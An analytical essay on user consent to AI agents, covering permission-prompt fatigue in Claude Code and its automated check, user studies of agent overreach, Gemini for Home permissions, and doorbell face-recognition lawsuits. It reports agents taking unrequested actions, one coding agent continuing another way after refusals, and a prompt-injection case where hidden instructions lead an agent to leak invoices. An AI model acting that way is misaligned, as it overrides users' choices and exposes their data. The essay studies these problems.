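Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a user wants a given command, or odds of 9 to 1. Learning that the user approved it raises the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91%. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.02. That is the same ratio as in the invented example of a preset that almost every household leaves on, so by this measure, a tired person's click is no better evidence of what they want than leaving the preset on.

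A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and users refused 3% of ordinary ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that the command was unwanted by about 4.5. The observer who began 90% sure that the command was wanted would drop to about 67%.

The figure of 1.12 is only an illustration, because it compares customers doing their own work (97%) with paid testers in an artificial environment (86.4%). The conclusion still holds for the testers alone, because even if they approved every ordinary prompt, the ratio could not exceed 100 ÷ 86.4, or about 1.16. The ratio could be much higher for customers. If they caught half of the dangerous commands in their own projects, it would be 97 ÷ 50, or about 1.9, but nobody has published how often they catch them.

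### How far the study reaches

Customers might do better than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose and were paid to get through the work. A programmer may well look harder at a request to delete things from their own project. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous.

Anthropic built the automated check, published the experiment and benefited from the result, which helped justify a change to its product. The check lets its agent work longer without interruption, and the company advertises that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its announcement also omits how many ordinary commands the check blocked during the experiment. This matters because software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous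 commands. There is some evidence from an earlier test in March, when the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but less strongly than it appears to, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because harm was unusually common in the flagged sessions.

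The largest difference between the study and home use is that the study covers coding rather than housekeeping. Programmers may face hundreds of prompts a day, many full of technical shorthand. A household prompt such as "Unlock the front door?" is far easier to understand, and most people would stop to think about it if nobody was outside.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is closer to household life. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the person had asked for.

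Thirty-four participants had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This ratio is clearly better than the one for Claude Code, and it has a firmer basis because both rates come from the same people. Even so, about one in five of the actions they approved was not required for the task.

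Participants approved some unrequested actions far more often than others. Most (88%) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless and even considerate. About a third let it buy travel insurance for $12, read private messages, look through recent bank transactions or permanently delete an old work timesheet. One in five let it post publicly that the user was travelling, which could let strangers know the user's home was empty.

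Some of these people may have wanted the insurance. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task, which a participant could sincerely welcome. No one risked real money or privacy. Participants also saw only 18 prompts, which took about eight seconds each on average, so fatigue had little time to build up. The experiment therefore probably shows fairly well how non-programmers treat an agent's requests on the first day, but not how they treat them after a year of use.

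### When people look closely

Programmers do pay attention to some prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 76.6% said they look more carefully when the agent asks to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. In addition, 30.8% said they take more care at work than on personal projects.

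Respondents reported being less careful with routine requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had given up on reading them all: "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

All of this is self-reported, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers missing more than six in seven dangerous commands, although the testers were different people. The practitioners probably describe what makes them alert more reliably than they estimate how often they are alert. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, and that a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting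 preference.

If people concentrate on risky or surprising requests, an obvious improvement is to ask only about those. Ashley Zlatinov, Anthropic's head of product public policy, argued for this at a webinar reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She said that an agent asking for approval every 15 or 20 seconds would cause "consent fatigue". She suggested that companies work out which high-risk areas always need consent and let users adjust the rest.

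A household agent could follow the same rule by asking before it makes a payment or unlocks a door, but not before it dims the lights. However, programmers' sense of risk does not transfer perfectly to the home. Of the practitioners, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read things than change them, but in a home, reading can mean watching a bedroom camera. Even among these practitioners, 58.9% would never give an agent access to their email or similar personal information. Alexa+, which can take dates from an emailed school schedule, depends on people granting that kind of access.

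Asking less often isn't enough by itself either. Yan gave another group an automated reviewer, which let 8 of the 18 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 unrequested actions, to the participant. With most of the routine prompts gone, participants still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than participants who had to decide on all 18.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions they had not requested, they approved 66.8% of them. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so the figure omits the more cautious decisions. But choosing "ask" evidently did not make people strict about what they approved.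 Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Similarly, someone who refuses to let a household agent ring a neighbour about a parcel may mean "don't phone" or "don't bother the neighbours", and an agent that assumes the first could text the neighbour instead.

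### Prompts that describe the consequence

The prompts are partly at fault. Most describe only the next step, and sometimes nothing in that step looks wrong. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

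The same could happen at home without any attacker. A family might tell its agent never to share the alarm code. Weeks later, the agent compiles notes for Maria, the house-sitter, from old messages, one of which includes the code, and asks, "Send house notes to Maria?" The family has approved of Maria and of sending her notes, so it would say yes.

Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each participant judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of them unsafe. Because each group saw both safe and unsafe requests, a likelihood ratio can be calculated for each design.

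| What the prompt showed | Approved safe requests | Approved unsafe requests | Likelihood ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

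In the last design, the prompt quoted the original restriction and added a sentence explaining that the attachment came from the full invoices and would now go to the auditor. It did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still made the decision. An approval under this design is about twice as informative as one under the short description.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organizing them is less certain, because the groups were so small that the true difference in unsafe approvals could be zero. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

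The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than anyone using a real agent, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. This may partly explain why they refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, while the Claude Code testers, who saw only one dangerous command, refused it 13.6% of the time. Better prompts also take time. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each take almost half an hour, so a household would accept them only for the few actions that matter most.

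### Who agreed to the automated check

Anthropic drew a different lesson from its results and took most of the decisions away from the user. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and small-team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set another default. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on nearly every plan by late November, but it "does not guarantee safety".

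People who had never chosen a setting saw a notice, and the check was then turned on for them. This is default acceptance, because Anthropic replaced a stream of weak approvals with one preset that users may not have noticed. In the command-line version, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session. An administrator can also decide for a company's employees by imposing or forbidding auto mode across the organization.

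Anthropic handled the change more carefully than Amazon handled its upgrade to Alexa+. It left existing choices in place, and on most plans it asked users with a different default, once, whether they wanted to switch. Anyone can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut. The new default offers protection to the many users who had already turned permission checks off. But Anthropic could have asked everyone the same one-time question, and then it would know how many users wanted the check.

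A user can also turn the check on while deciding something else. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", while another approves the plan but keeps manual review of each edit. Someone who has thought hard about the plan may pick the first option without considering how the agent will get permission afterwards. Besides having software look for danger, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

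The strongest argument for the default is that the check stops harmful commands better than most people do, so a user who cares about safety should want it. This is persuasive for users who click through prompts. For users who review each action, Anthropic conceded in March that the check was "arguably a regression". A default chosen for the typical user leaves these careful users to notice and reverse it.

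The check is also weaker at establishing what the user agreed to than at blocking danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something risky that went beyond its instructions. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work. In other cases, it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

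Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In its later tests, the share of deliberate attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after outside testers at Apollo Research helped find weaknesses. Those tests don't show whether the check has become better at recognizing consent, because they measured only attacks. An automated reviewer that relies on earlier approvals can also mistake a "yes" that the user clicked without reading for informed permission.

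In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The August data covers only Claude Code, but people use these apps for much more than programming. A check designed to stop irreversible or destructive actions may prevent an agent from deleting a family's photo archive. It is less suited to catching a restaurant booking on the wrong night or a safe purchase that nobody in the house wanted.

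## Gemini for Home and the limits of advance permission

The testers in the Claude Code study might have caught the dangerous command if they had read it carefully. Careful reading helps less when a person gives an agent broad permission in advance, because much of what the agent will do is still undecided. Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays, is a fair test because Google discloses a good deal about it. Someone could read all of those disclosures before installing the assistant and still not foresee what the permission covers.

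### What the assistant can reach

Google opened early access to Gemini for Home in the United States in October 2025, and the basic upgrade was free. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) suggested using it to switch lights on and off, lock all the doors, show the backyard camera and add appointments to a shared family calendar. The next summer, *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026) included closing the garage door, preheating a smart oven and starting the vacuum cleaner. People with the Advanced plan of a paid subscription can also ask what their cameras have recorded.

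Someone in the household has to acknowledge a disclosure about the assistant's AI features. Google states that this acknowledgment "applies to all current and future devices and users in the home". A person who accepts it with one speaker in the kitchen has therefore accepted it for a doorbell camera bought two years later and for a lodger who hasn't moved in yet. Google asks the person who accepted the disclosure to discuss it with everyone else, including children and guests.

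As of August 2026, a newly installed assistant had these settings:

| Setting | At installation |
|---|---|
| Saving an adult's requests ("Home History") | On, for 18 months |
| Using saved requests to train AI models | On, through the same switch |
| Home History for teenagers above the age of consent | Off |
| Home History for younger children and unidentified guests | Locked off |
| Saving audio recordings to improve Google's services | Off |
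| Searching camera history, for members whose voices the assistant recognizes | On, with a suitable camera and subscription |

Some of these defaults are cautious. Google does not train its models on what unidentified guests say, and its human reviewers may read requests but do not see video or hear audio unless the user separately agrees. An attentive reader of the disclosure would learn a lot about how Google handles data, but less about the actions the assistant might take. Google's main advice on mistakes is to double-check the assistant's responses. A user can check a recipe before following it, but if the assistant opens the garage door by mistake, checking may come too late.

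### Choosing the action at run time

One of Alexander's suggested requests is "it's a little chilly this morning, can you heat things up?" The speaker names neither a device nor a temperature, so the assistant has to choose both. In most homes it will presumably turn up the thermostat, and anyone who dislikes the result can say so.

But what the assistant can do also depends on things that change after the household gives permission. Google advertises automations that work across speakers, cameras and outlets. Suppose a family connects a smart outlet to control a lamp, and in winter somebody plugs a portable heater into it. If the assistant responds to the remark about the cold by switching on that outlet, it stays within its permission, but the family now has a heater running in a room that may be empty. Google could not have warned them about this in its terms, because the risk came from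 how they later used the outlet.

In 2025, researchers showed that outside content could make the assistant operate home appliances, and Google fixed the flaws.

Google's terms for the Gemini app are more direct about unexpected actions. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely. The notice covers Gemini on phones, the web, cars and Google's television system, but does not list home speakers or displays. A living room with a Google television and a Google speaker can therefore contain two Gemini assistants under different terms, and few of the people talking to them would guess this.

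### Combining harmless sources

Another suggested request is "when did the nanny arrive yesterday?" Alexander explains that once the owner has tagged a familiar face, the assistant checks the doorbell history to answer. A face tag puts a name in an alert and a doorbell clip shows somebody on the step, but together they record when the nanny arrives for work. The parents may be glad of this record, but they could easily have set up both features to find out about parcels and visitors, without meaning to keep records on an employee.

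The assistant can also work out when a particular car left the driveway. Since recognized household members can search the camera history, a woman who installs a camera to watch for burglars may also have let her partner check when she went out. Each of them might have accepted the camera and the voice assistant separately without thinking of this use.

Jenkins and colleagues describe less obvious inferences. An agent that arranges pet-care deliveries could reveal when a home is empty, which would help a scammer. An agent that often reads messages aloud to someone could infer that they have poor eyesight. These are experts' scenarios rather than recorded incidents, but neither requires the agent to collect information people would normally consider sensitive.

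The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of sources. With *n* sources, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 ways to combine two or more. A household that connects eight (such as the lights, locks, thermostat, doorbell, indoor camera, calendar, shopping list and face tags) creates 247 combinations, and a ninth source adds another 255. Nearly all of them are uninteresting, but a person who approves the sources one at a time has considered none of the combinations, and no company could usefully list them all.

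A company can rule out some uses of what it infers. Google, for instance, does not use sensitive categories such as health or religion to personalize ads. A promise like that is easier to understand than a list of sensors, but it is useful only as long as the company keeps it.

### Changing the purpose

Google extended the assistant during 2026, much as Amazon did with Alexa+. Droid Life (2026) reports that in June Google brought camera questions and daily summaries, which had been available only in the United States, to every country where the assistant works. People had to subscribe to get these new abilities. A change of purpose is harder to notice than a new ability, because the product can look the same afterwards.

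*Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old and new wording on advertising in Google's privacy policy. The policy used to rule out personalized ads based on a user's content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. Since October 16, it has made an exception for people who choose to share that content with another Google service where personalized ads can appear.

The main way to do so is Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google's AI products draw on a person's own apps. Someone might connect Gmail so that Search can find a hotel booking and suggest restaurants nearby. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an analysis by the Taiwan-based anoni.net community, found that connecting an app once opens its data to all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and News. Google says that connecting apps is opt-in, that advertisers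 cannot see the inbox, and that it does not base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. But Google also says on its help page that it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from those sources to show ads.

The exception affects only people who chose to connect these apps, but those who connected Gmail in the summer did so when Google's policy still ruled out such ads. They chose the restaurant suggestions. The only sign that they accept the ads is that they haven't disconnected Gmail since, and they may not have heard about the change. Sood (2026) similarly writes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that people who are comfortable with Google using their information to answer a question may not want it used to choose advertisements.

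The exception doesn't appear to cover Gemini for Home. Google's new wording concerns data that people connect to Search or the Gemini app, and only Search may use that data for ads. In August, Google told owners that it does not use their interactions with Gemini for Home to show them ads. Households that switched from the older Google Assistant gained some protection, because Google may use the text of Assistant requests for advertising, although it does not use home video, audio or sensor readings that way.

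The protection has a gap, though. When someone uses Gemini for Home to reach another Google service, that service's terms apply. Google's example is playing a song. If a person has connected Gmail to Search and the kitchen speaker uses a Search service to answer their question, it is unclear which rule governs the request. Few people think about which service is answering when they talk to a speaker.

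A second change, in November, gave users more control. Until then, people who wanted to keep their history in the Gemini app had to let Google use it for training. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that Google was separating the two settings, with both off by default. The same update had a drawback for anyone who keeps history off, because Google will now save their conversations for around two months, about twenty times the previous 72 hours.

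McNeal's report covers only the Gemini app. In June, Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* described a single switch for the home assistant that both saves requests and allows Google to train on them. With that switch off, Google keeps requests for up to 24 hours. Unless Google has changed this since, people with speakers have neither the new choice nor the longer retention.

### Withdrawing too late

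A household can turn off Home History and delete its contents, and Google then begins removing the data from its storage systems. If Google has already trained a model on the requests, deleting them doesn't undo the training. Even removing a person from the home's account may take up to five minutes to take effect. Usually nobody would notice the delay, but it could matter if that person is a former partner who can still open the door.

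Google's other products retain more data. When human reviewers have read a conversation from the Gemini app, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. The notice that describes this doesn't cover home speakers, so the three-year period may not apply to them. Deleting Gemini activity also leaves in place any information that Gemini has passed to services such as YouTube or Wallet. Sood adds that information in a person's Search history may remain after they disconnect Gmail or delete the original email.

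Permission is even harder to withdraw once an outside company has the clips. Google may share camera clips with a home security firm if the owner or another member of the household gives permission. If one member agrees and another later withdraws the permission, Google can stop sending clips, but the firm may still hold the earlier ones under its own terms.

An action can also continue after the user withdraws permission for it. In another hypothetical case, someone asks the assistant to preheat the oven, becomes uneasy and disconnects the oven from their account. The oven would presumably stay on, and the assistant could no longer turn it off. A safer system would check for unfinished tasks before disconnecting a device and ask the user what to do about them.

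### Losing a function by refusing

Consent is less voluntary when a person can protect their data only by giving up something useful. *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that opting out limits Personal Intelligence. Some loss is unavoidable, since Search can't find a hotel booking in an inbox it isn't allowed to read. But people needn't lose features to keep their email out of advertising, because Search could use an email to suggest a restaurant without also using it to choose an ad.

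Suppose 1,000 people want Search to read their email, but 700 of them object to ads based on it. If Google offers the two only as a pair, the other 300 will all accept, and perhaps half of the 700 will decide that the convenience is worth it. Of those 650 acceptances, 350 (54%) come from people who object to the ads. Nobody forced them to accept, but Google would be wrong to report that 65% of people are happy with the ads.

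Google can fairly answer that advertising pays for free services, and many users would probably rather see ads than pay. That is a reason to offer the trade openly, with a paid alternative, but it doesn't apply to people who already pay. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum from before the November change, a paying subscriber asked why customers had to "choose between losing their ongoing project context or giving up their data privacy", and pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already kept the two settings apart. One complaint doesn't show how many people minded, but by separating the settings, Google showed that it never needed to tie them together.

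A parent who wants to check next week what the children asked the assistant, or whether somebody told it to unlock the door, needs the saved history. Because a single switch controls both history and training, the parent can keep that history only by letting Google train on those requests. The people most inclined to supervise the agent therefore have to give up more of their privacy.

The pressure also grows over time. Someone who refuses Personal Intelligence on the first day gives up a feature they have never used, but someone who has relied on it for a year to find bookings has to change a routine to refuse a new condition.

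### Delegating to a housekeeper

People often delegate on vague terms. A family that hires a housekeeper may give her a key, ask her to keep the house tidy, and leave for work. She decides which chores to do, and she learns when the family is away, which she will still remember after she leaves the job. Few people would say the family hadn't consented just because they didn't foresee each chore. If informed consent required people to foresee every act, very little delegation between humans would qualify.

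That is a good reason not to demand so much foresight of people who use AI agents. It also makes the first of Gemini's gaps, choosing actions at run time, look less serious than the others. A housekeeper knows that "tidy the study" doesn't include reading the letters on the desk, and language models have much of this common sense too. Most families would be happy to let either decide how to warm a cold room.

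Other conditions make the arrangement with a housekeeper workable. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures for complaints and repair. A housekeeper's employer usually has all of these. They can tell her to stop, they see the results every evening, and if she breaks a vase they know whom to talk to. With Gemini, a household can intervene in most tasks and see whether the lights are on. It can see much less of what happens to its data, and if something goes wrong, the fault may lie with Google, the maker of the lock or an outside service.

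Trust in a housekeeper also grows gradually. A cautious family may stay home for her first few visits and give her a key later. The same family could connect its lights to Gemini first and its locks after a few months without trouble. Google's disclosure doesn't encourage this, since one acknowledgment covers every future device, but a household can still do it.

A discreet housekeeper may know when each member of the family comes and goes, but she would probably hesitate if a husband asked her to list the times his wife went out last month. The assistant can answer such a question for any member with access to the cameras, and it searches the recordings instead of relying on memory. Families could reasonably want some questions to be off limits, or to require the agreement of the person they concern.

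Finally, a housekeeper's duties don't change without her employer knowing. If a cleaning agency announced that its staff would start noting the brands in clients' cupboards for advertisers, clients would expect to be able to refuse and keep the cleaning. Google promises to inform owners of home devices when it changes how it uses their information, and to keep giving them "appropriate means" to manage it. The comparison with a housekeeper holds only if those means let a household refuse the new use and keep the help it originally agreed to.

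## Doorbell face recognition and people who never agreed

A family can decide how far to trust a household agent, but it can't make that decision for the courier at the door. The courier is a bystander, a person affected by a household device who did not install it. Cameras that recognize faces show the problem clearly because they can identify bystanders by name. AI agents such as Gemini for Home use what these cameras record, although the cameras are not agents themselves.

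### How a doorbell learns a face

Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, launched its Familiar Faces feature in the United States in December 2025. It is off until the camera's owner turns it on. Face recognition software typically converts a face into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the positions and proportions of its features, and compares it with stored faceprints. According to a Ring support page quoted in Hecht Partners' legal complaint *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), the camera adds a person to the owner's library when it detects their face. Once the owner enters a name, the alert changes from "Person at Front Door" to "Chris at Front Door".

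The library holds up to 50 named people and keeps strangers as unnamed profiles. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without a recognition and any profile after 180 days without one. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the limit for unnamed profiles ranges from 30 to 180 days, depending on how long the customer stores video. If a courier comes every week, each recognition would restart the count, so Ring might never delete her profile.

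Ring runs the face recognition on its own servers. It told the foundation that it doesn't train models on the face data and has no technical way to find every camera that has seen a particular person. When the foundation asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone except the camera's owner, the company pointed to a message in its app reminding customers that the law may require them to obtain consent.

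Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature, familiar face detection, which the owner also turns on. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) notes that the feature can use body size and clothing colour to help identify someone whose face is hidden. Google likewise tells owners to check local privacy law before they save anyone's face. In October 2026, Apple announced its own cameras with face recognition, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

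Because both features are opt-in, an owner who uses one almost certainly wants it, but the owner's choice is no evidence of what visitors want. Unless the owner asks first, the camera is as likely to process a visitor who objects as one who doesn't mind, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Even the automatic upgrade to Alexa+ gave slightly better evidence of what the account holder wanted, because the account holder could reverse it.

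### The 2026 lawsuits

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on June 1, 2026. He alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives. He wants to represent everyone in the country whose face data the feature has collected, and is seeking at least $5 million. He is suing under Virginia consumer and computer-crime statutes and bringing common-law claims such as intrusion upon seclusion, roughly an offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs. He also alleges that Ring can keep face data beyond its stated limits, because customers who cancel their subscription and later return find their saved profiles still there.

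Eight other Virginia residents filed *Fennessy v. Google* in California on June 29. SmarterArticles reports that they have never bought a Nest product or accepted Google's terms. They allege that Nest cameras scan every face in view, and that bystanders can't consent to a feature only the owner can activate. Two days later, Barbara Trevino, a Californian who walks past Nest cameras in her neighbourhood, sued Google under California privacy law.

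In September a judge combined these two cases with a third, *Miller v. Google*. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reported in early October that there was no settlement, and Google's response was due on December 1. As of early November, no court had found either company liable or allowed any of these cases to proceed as a class action.

Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss Sigwalt's case in September. One of their two arguments, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), is that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the cameras processed their own faces. It is reasonable to ask plaintiffs for this, but a bystander may have no way to show it, because only the owner can open the library and look. The *Fennessy* plaintiffs allege that Google built its system so that they could not find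 out which cameras had scanned them. If Ring cannot search its cameras for one person, it might not be able to tell Sigwalt which doorbells hold his face, though the same limit would also protect him from anyone else who wants to trace his movements.

Amazon also argues that plaintiffs cannot stretch general state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorized. Sigwalt points out that Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, where biometric laws are stricter, and argues that it could protect people elsewhere too. The exclusions show that Ring can withhold the feature, but not that it could offer a version that gets visitors' consent, which may be much harder. Amazon may well win on the law, but neither of its arguments depends on visitors having agreed.

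SmarterArticles also mentions a reassurance, reported by the technology site CNET, that the face data stays on the device. Ring's help page contradicts this, stating that profiles are stored in the cloud. Local storage would reduce the risk of a leak or misuse by the company, but the visitor still wouldn't have agreed to the faceprint.

### What Illinois law requires

Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must do three things before it obtains someone's faceprint or voiceprint:

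1. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
2. Tell them in writing why, and for how long.
3. Get their written consent.

The law protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, so a company owes these duties even to people who have never bought anything from it. A doorbell owner's click to accept the terms would not count as consent from everyone the camera records.

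A doorbell can hardly meet these conditions for strangers. To check whether a visitor has consented, the software would have to compare their face with the faces of people who have, which requires measuring it first. A householder could get signed consent from a sister and a regular babysitter, but the camera would still scan the courier. This is probably why both companies left Illinois out instead of adding a consent form. Google describes excluding Illinois as a precaution.

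The protection depends on where the camera is. A Chicago resident who visits a friend in Indiana can have her face added to a library there, while an Indiana courier is protected from both features when working in Chicago.

Companies have good financial reasons to take biometric law seriously. Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by lawyers suing Google in another case, lists a settlement of about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, one of $8.75 million over voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren, and $1.375 billion that Google paid to Texas. Settling a case does not mean that a company broke the law, but these sums make it easy to see why Ring and Google would not offer one camera feature in Illinois.

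The Illinois law also applies to voices. In the Alexa voiceprint case that Levine described, the court has certified a class, which lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people in the same position. Certification does not decide whether Amazon broke the law. If the parties settle in mediation, the court will not rule on how the law applies to a speaker that a whole household shares. One account holder's acceptance of the Alexa terms is hard to reconcile with a law that requires written consent from each person.

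### Six parts of consent

Lawsuits establish what companies may do, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary people find acceptable. Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *More than just informed*, surveyed 360 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each respondent read three of six short stories about someone near another person's device:

- a delivery driver whose route includes many smart doorbells
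- a plumber working near a customer's smart speaker
- a gardener whose neighbour's security camera also films his yard
- a woman working from home in a living room where her husband has installed a motion sensor
- a guest in a short-term rental with a camera on the bedside table
- a guest in a rental whose smart lock records every time the door is locked or unlocked

Respondents rated the data collection from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable), then rated it again after learning that one part, or "facet", of consent was missing. The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67. Of the individual ratings, 58% did not change, 39% fell and 3% rose.

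The table shows how much each missing facet lowered the rating. The figures are based on the study's regression estimates, which adjust for the device and the relationship.

| Facet | What respondents learned | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person felt pressured into being near the device | 1.4 |
| Informed | Nobody had told the person about the data collection | 0.9 |
| Enthusiastic | The person was not enthusiastic about being near it | 0.8 |
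| Unburdensome | The person would find it very hard to stop the collection | 0.6 |
| Revertible | The person could not delete the data | 0.4 |
| Specific | The person could not choose what the device recorded | 0.4 |

Pressure mattered most, and companies don't relieve it by mainly reminding owners to tell bystanders about the camera. A nanny can know exactly what the doorbell records and still feel pressure to accept it because she fears for her job if she objects.

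The gap between pressure and lack of information may be smaller than it looks. Some respondents probably already assumed that nobody had told the visitor, so learning it gave them no reason to lower their rating. When Chiang and colleagues asked directly which parts of consent mattered, respondents agreed most strongly that being informed was important. Lack of information was also the most common problem in their own lives, with 48% saying nobody had informed them about data collection by someone else's device and 9% saying they had felt pressured to be near one. The stories were hypothetical and none involved an AI agent, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

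Seventy-eight percent of respondents considered the device's owner "very responsible" for obtaining consent, and 81% thought the bystander had no responsibility for it. Respondents were split over manufacturers, with 28% choosing "very responsible" and 32% "not responsible".

Ring and Google could cite this to support their reminders to owners. Many respondents explained that the owner had chosen to buy the device and where to put it, which is a good reason. But an owner can't ask for consent in advance from a courier they have never met. If owners are responsible for consent they can't get, the responsible choice may be to leave face recognition off, and a company that sells the feature has little reason to recommend that.

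### What AI personalization changes

Chiang and Cobb (2026) argue in *Do we have a shared understanding of consent?* that consent would have the same problems without AI-driven personalization, even if companies collected only the data they needed. They attribute those problems to unequal power and social norms. Their short workshop paper draws on early results from interviews with experts, so this is more an argument than a finding. The survey fits it well, though, because people objected even to smart locks and motion sensors, which need no AI, when the person near them had no real choice.

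AI makes the consequences for bystanders more serious. Tracking a visitor used to mean watching weeks of video, but an agent that can search recordings by name makes it easy. Misidentification, which Ring warns can occur, is a nuisance in an alert but would be dangerous if an agent relied on the name to unlock the door.

The experts whom Chiang and Cobb interviewed disagreed about what consent is for, which affects what a company owes a bystander. Some thought it was meant to respect people's autonomy, so nothing can replace asking them. Others saw it as a way for people to protect their privacy and safety. On that view, deleting a stranger's faceprint at once might be good enough, and perhaps better than interrupting every visitor to ask for consent. The experts also differed on whether withdrawing consent should erase data already collected or only stop further collection. Only erasure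 would be much use to a visitor who learns about the camera on the way out.

### Who can realistically refuse

**Guests.** A dinner guest can ask a friend to turn off a speaker, and many friends would. Few guests ask, because it can sound like an accusation. Asking at the front door is also too late, because the camera has already recorded them. The host could solve this by mentioning the camera in the invitation. People renting a holiday home can book somewhere else if the listing describes the devices. If they find out on arrival, after they have paid, refusing may mean losing the holiday. Of the respondents who had stayed in short-term rentals, 46% had noticed smart devices there.

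**Domestic workers.** A plumber with plenty of customers can ask for the kitchen speaker to be unplugged for an hour and lose little if the customer says no, but a nanny usually depends on one family for her wages. One respondent thought that a plumber who minded being seen or heard at work "should seek a different line of work". Very few people can realistically do that, and it would be strange to expect it of someone who wants to avoid a faceprint. Parents have a legitimate interest in knowing who is with their children. They could describe the cameras at the interview, when a nanny who refuses loses only a job offer, and ask again before adding a feature such as face recognition, without making her job depend on the answer.

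Couriers have even less choice, because they can't do their job without approaching the cameras. Amazon says that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in ten had face recognition on, a driver would pass at least 15 of these cameras a day without knowing which ones they were. According to Senator Edward Markey's office, drivers who wanted Ring to delete their data would have to ask each camera's owner separately, possibly at "hundreds or thousands of homes".

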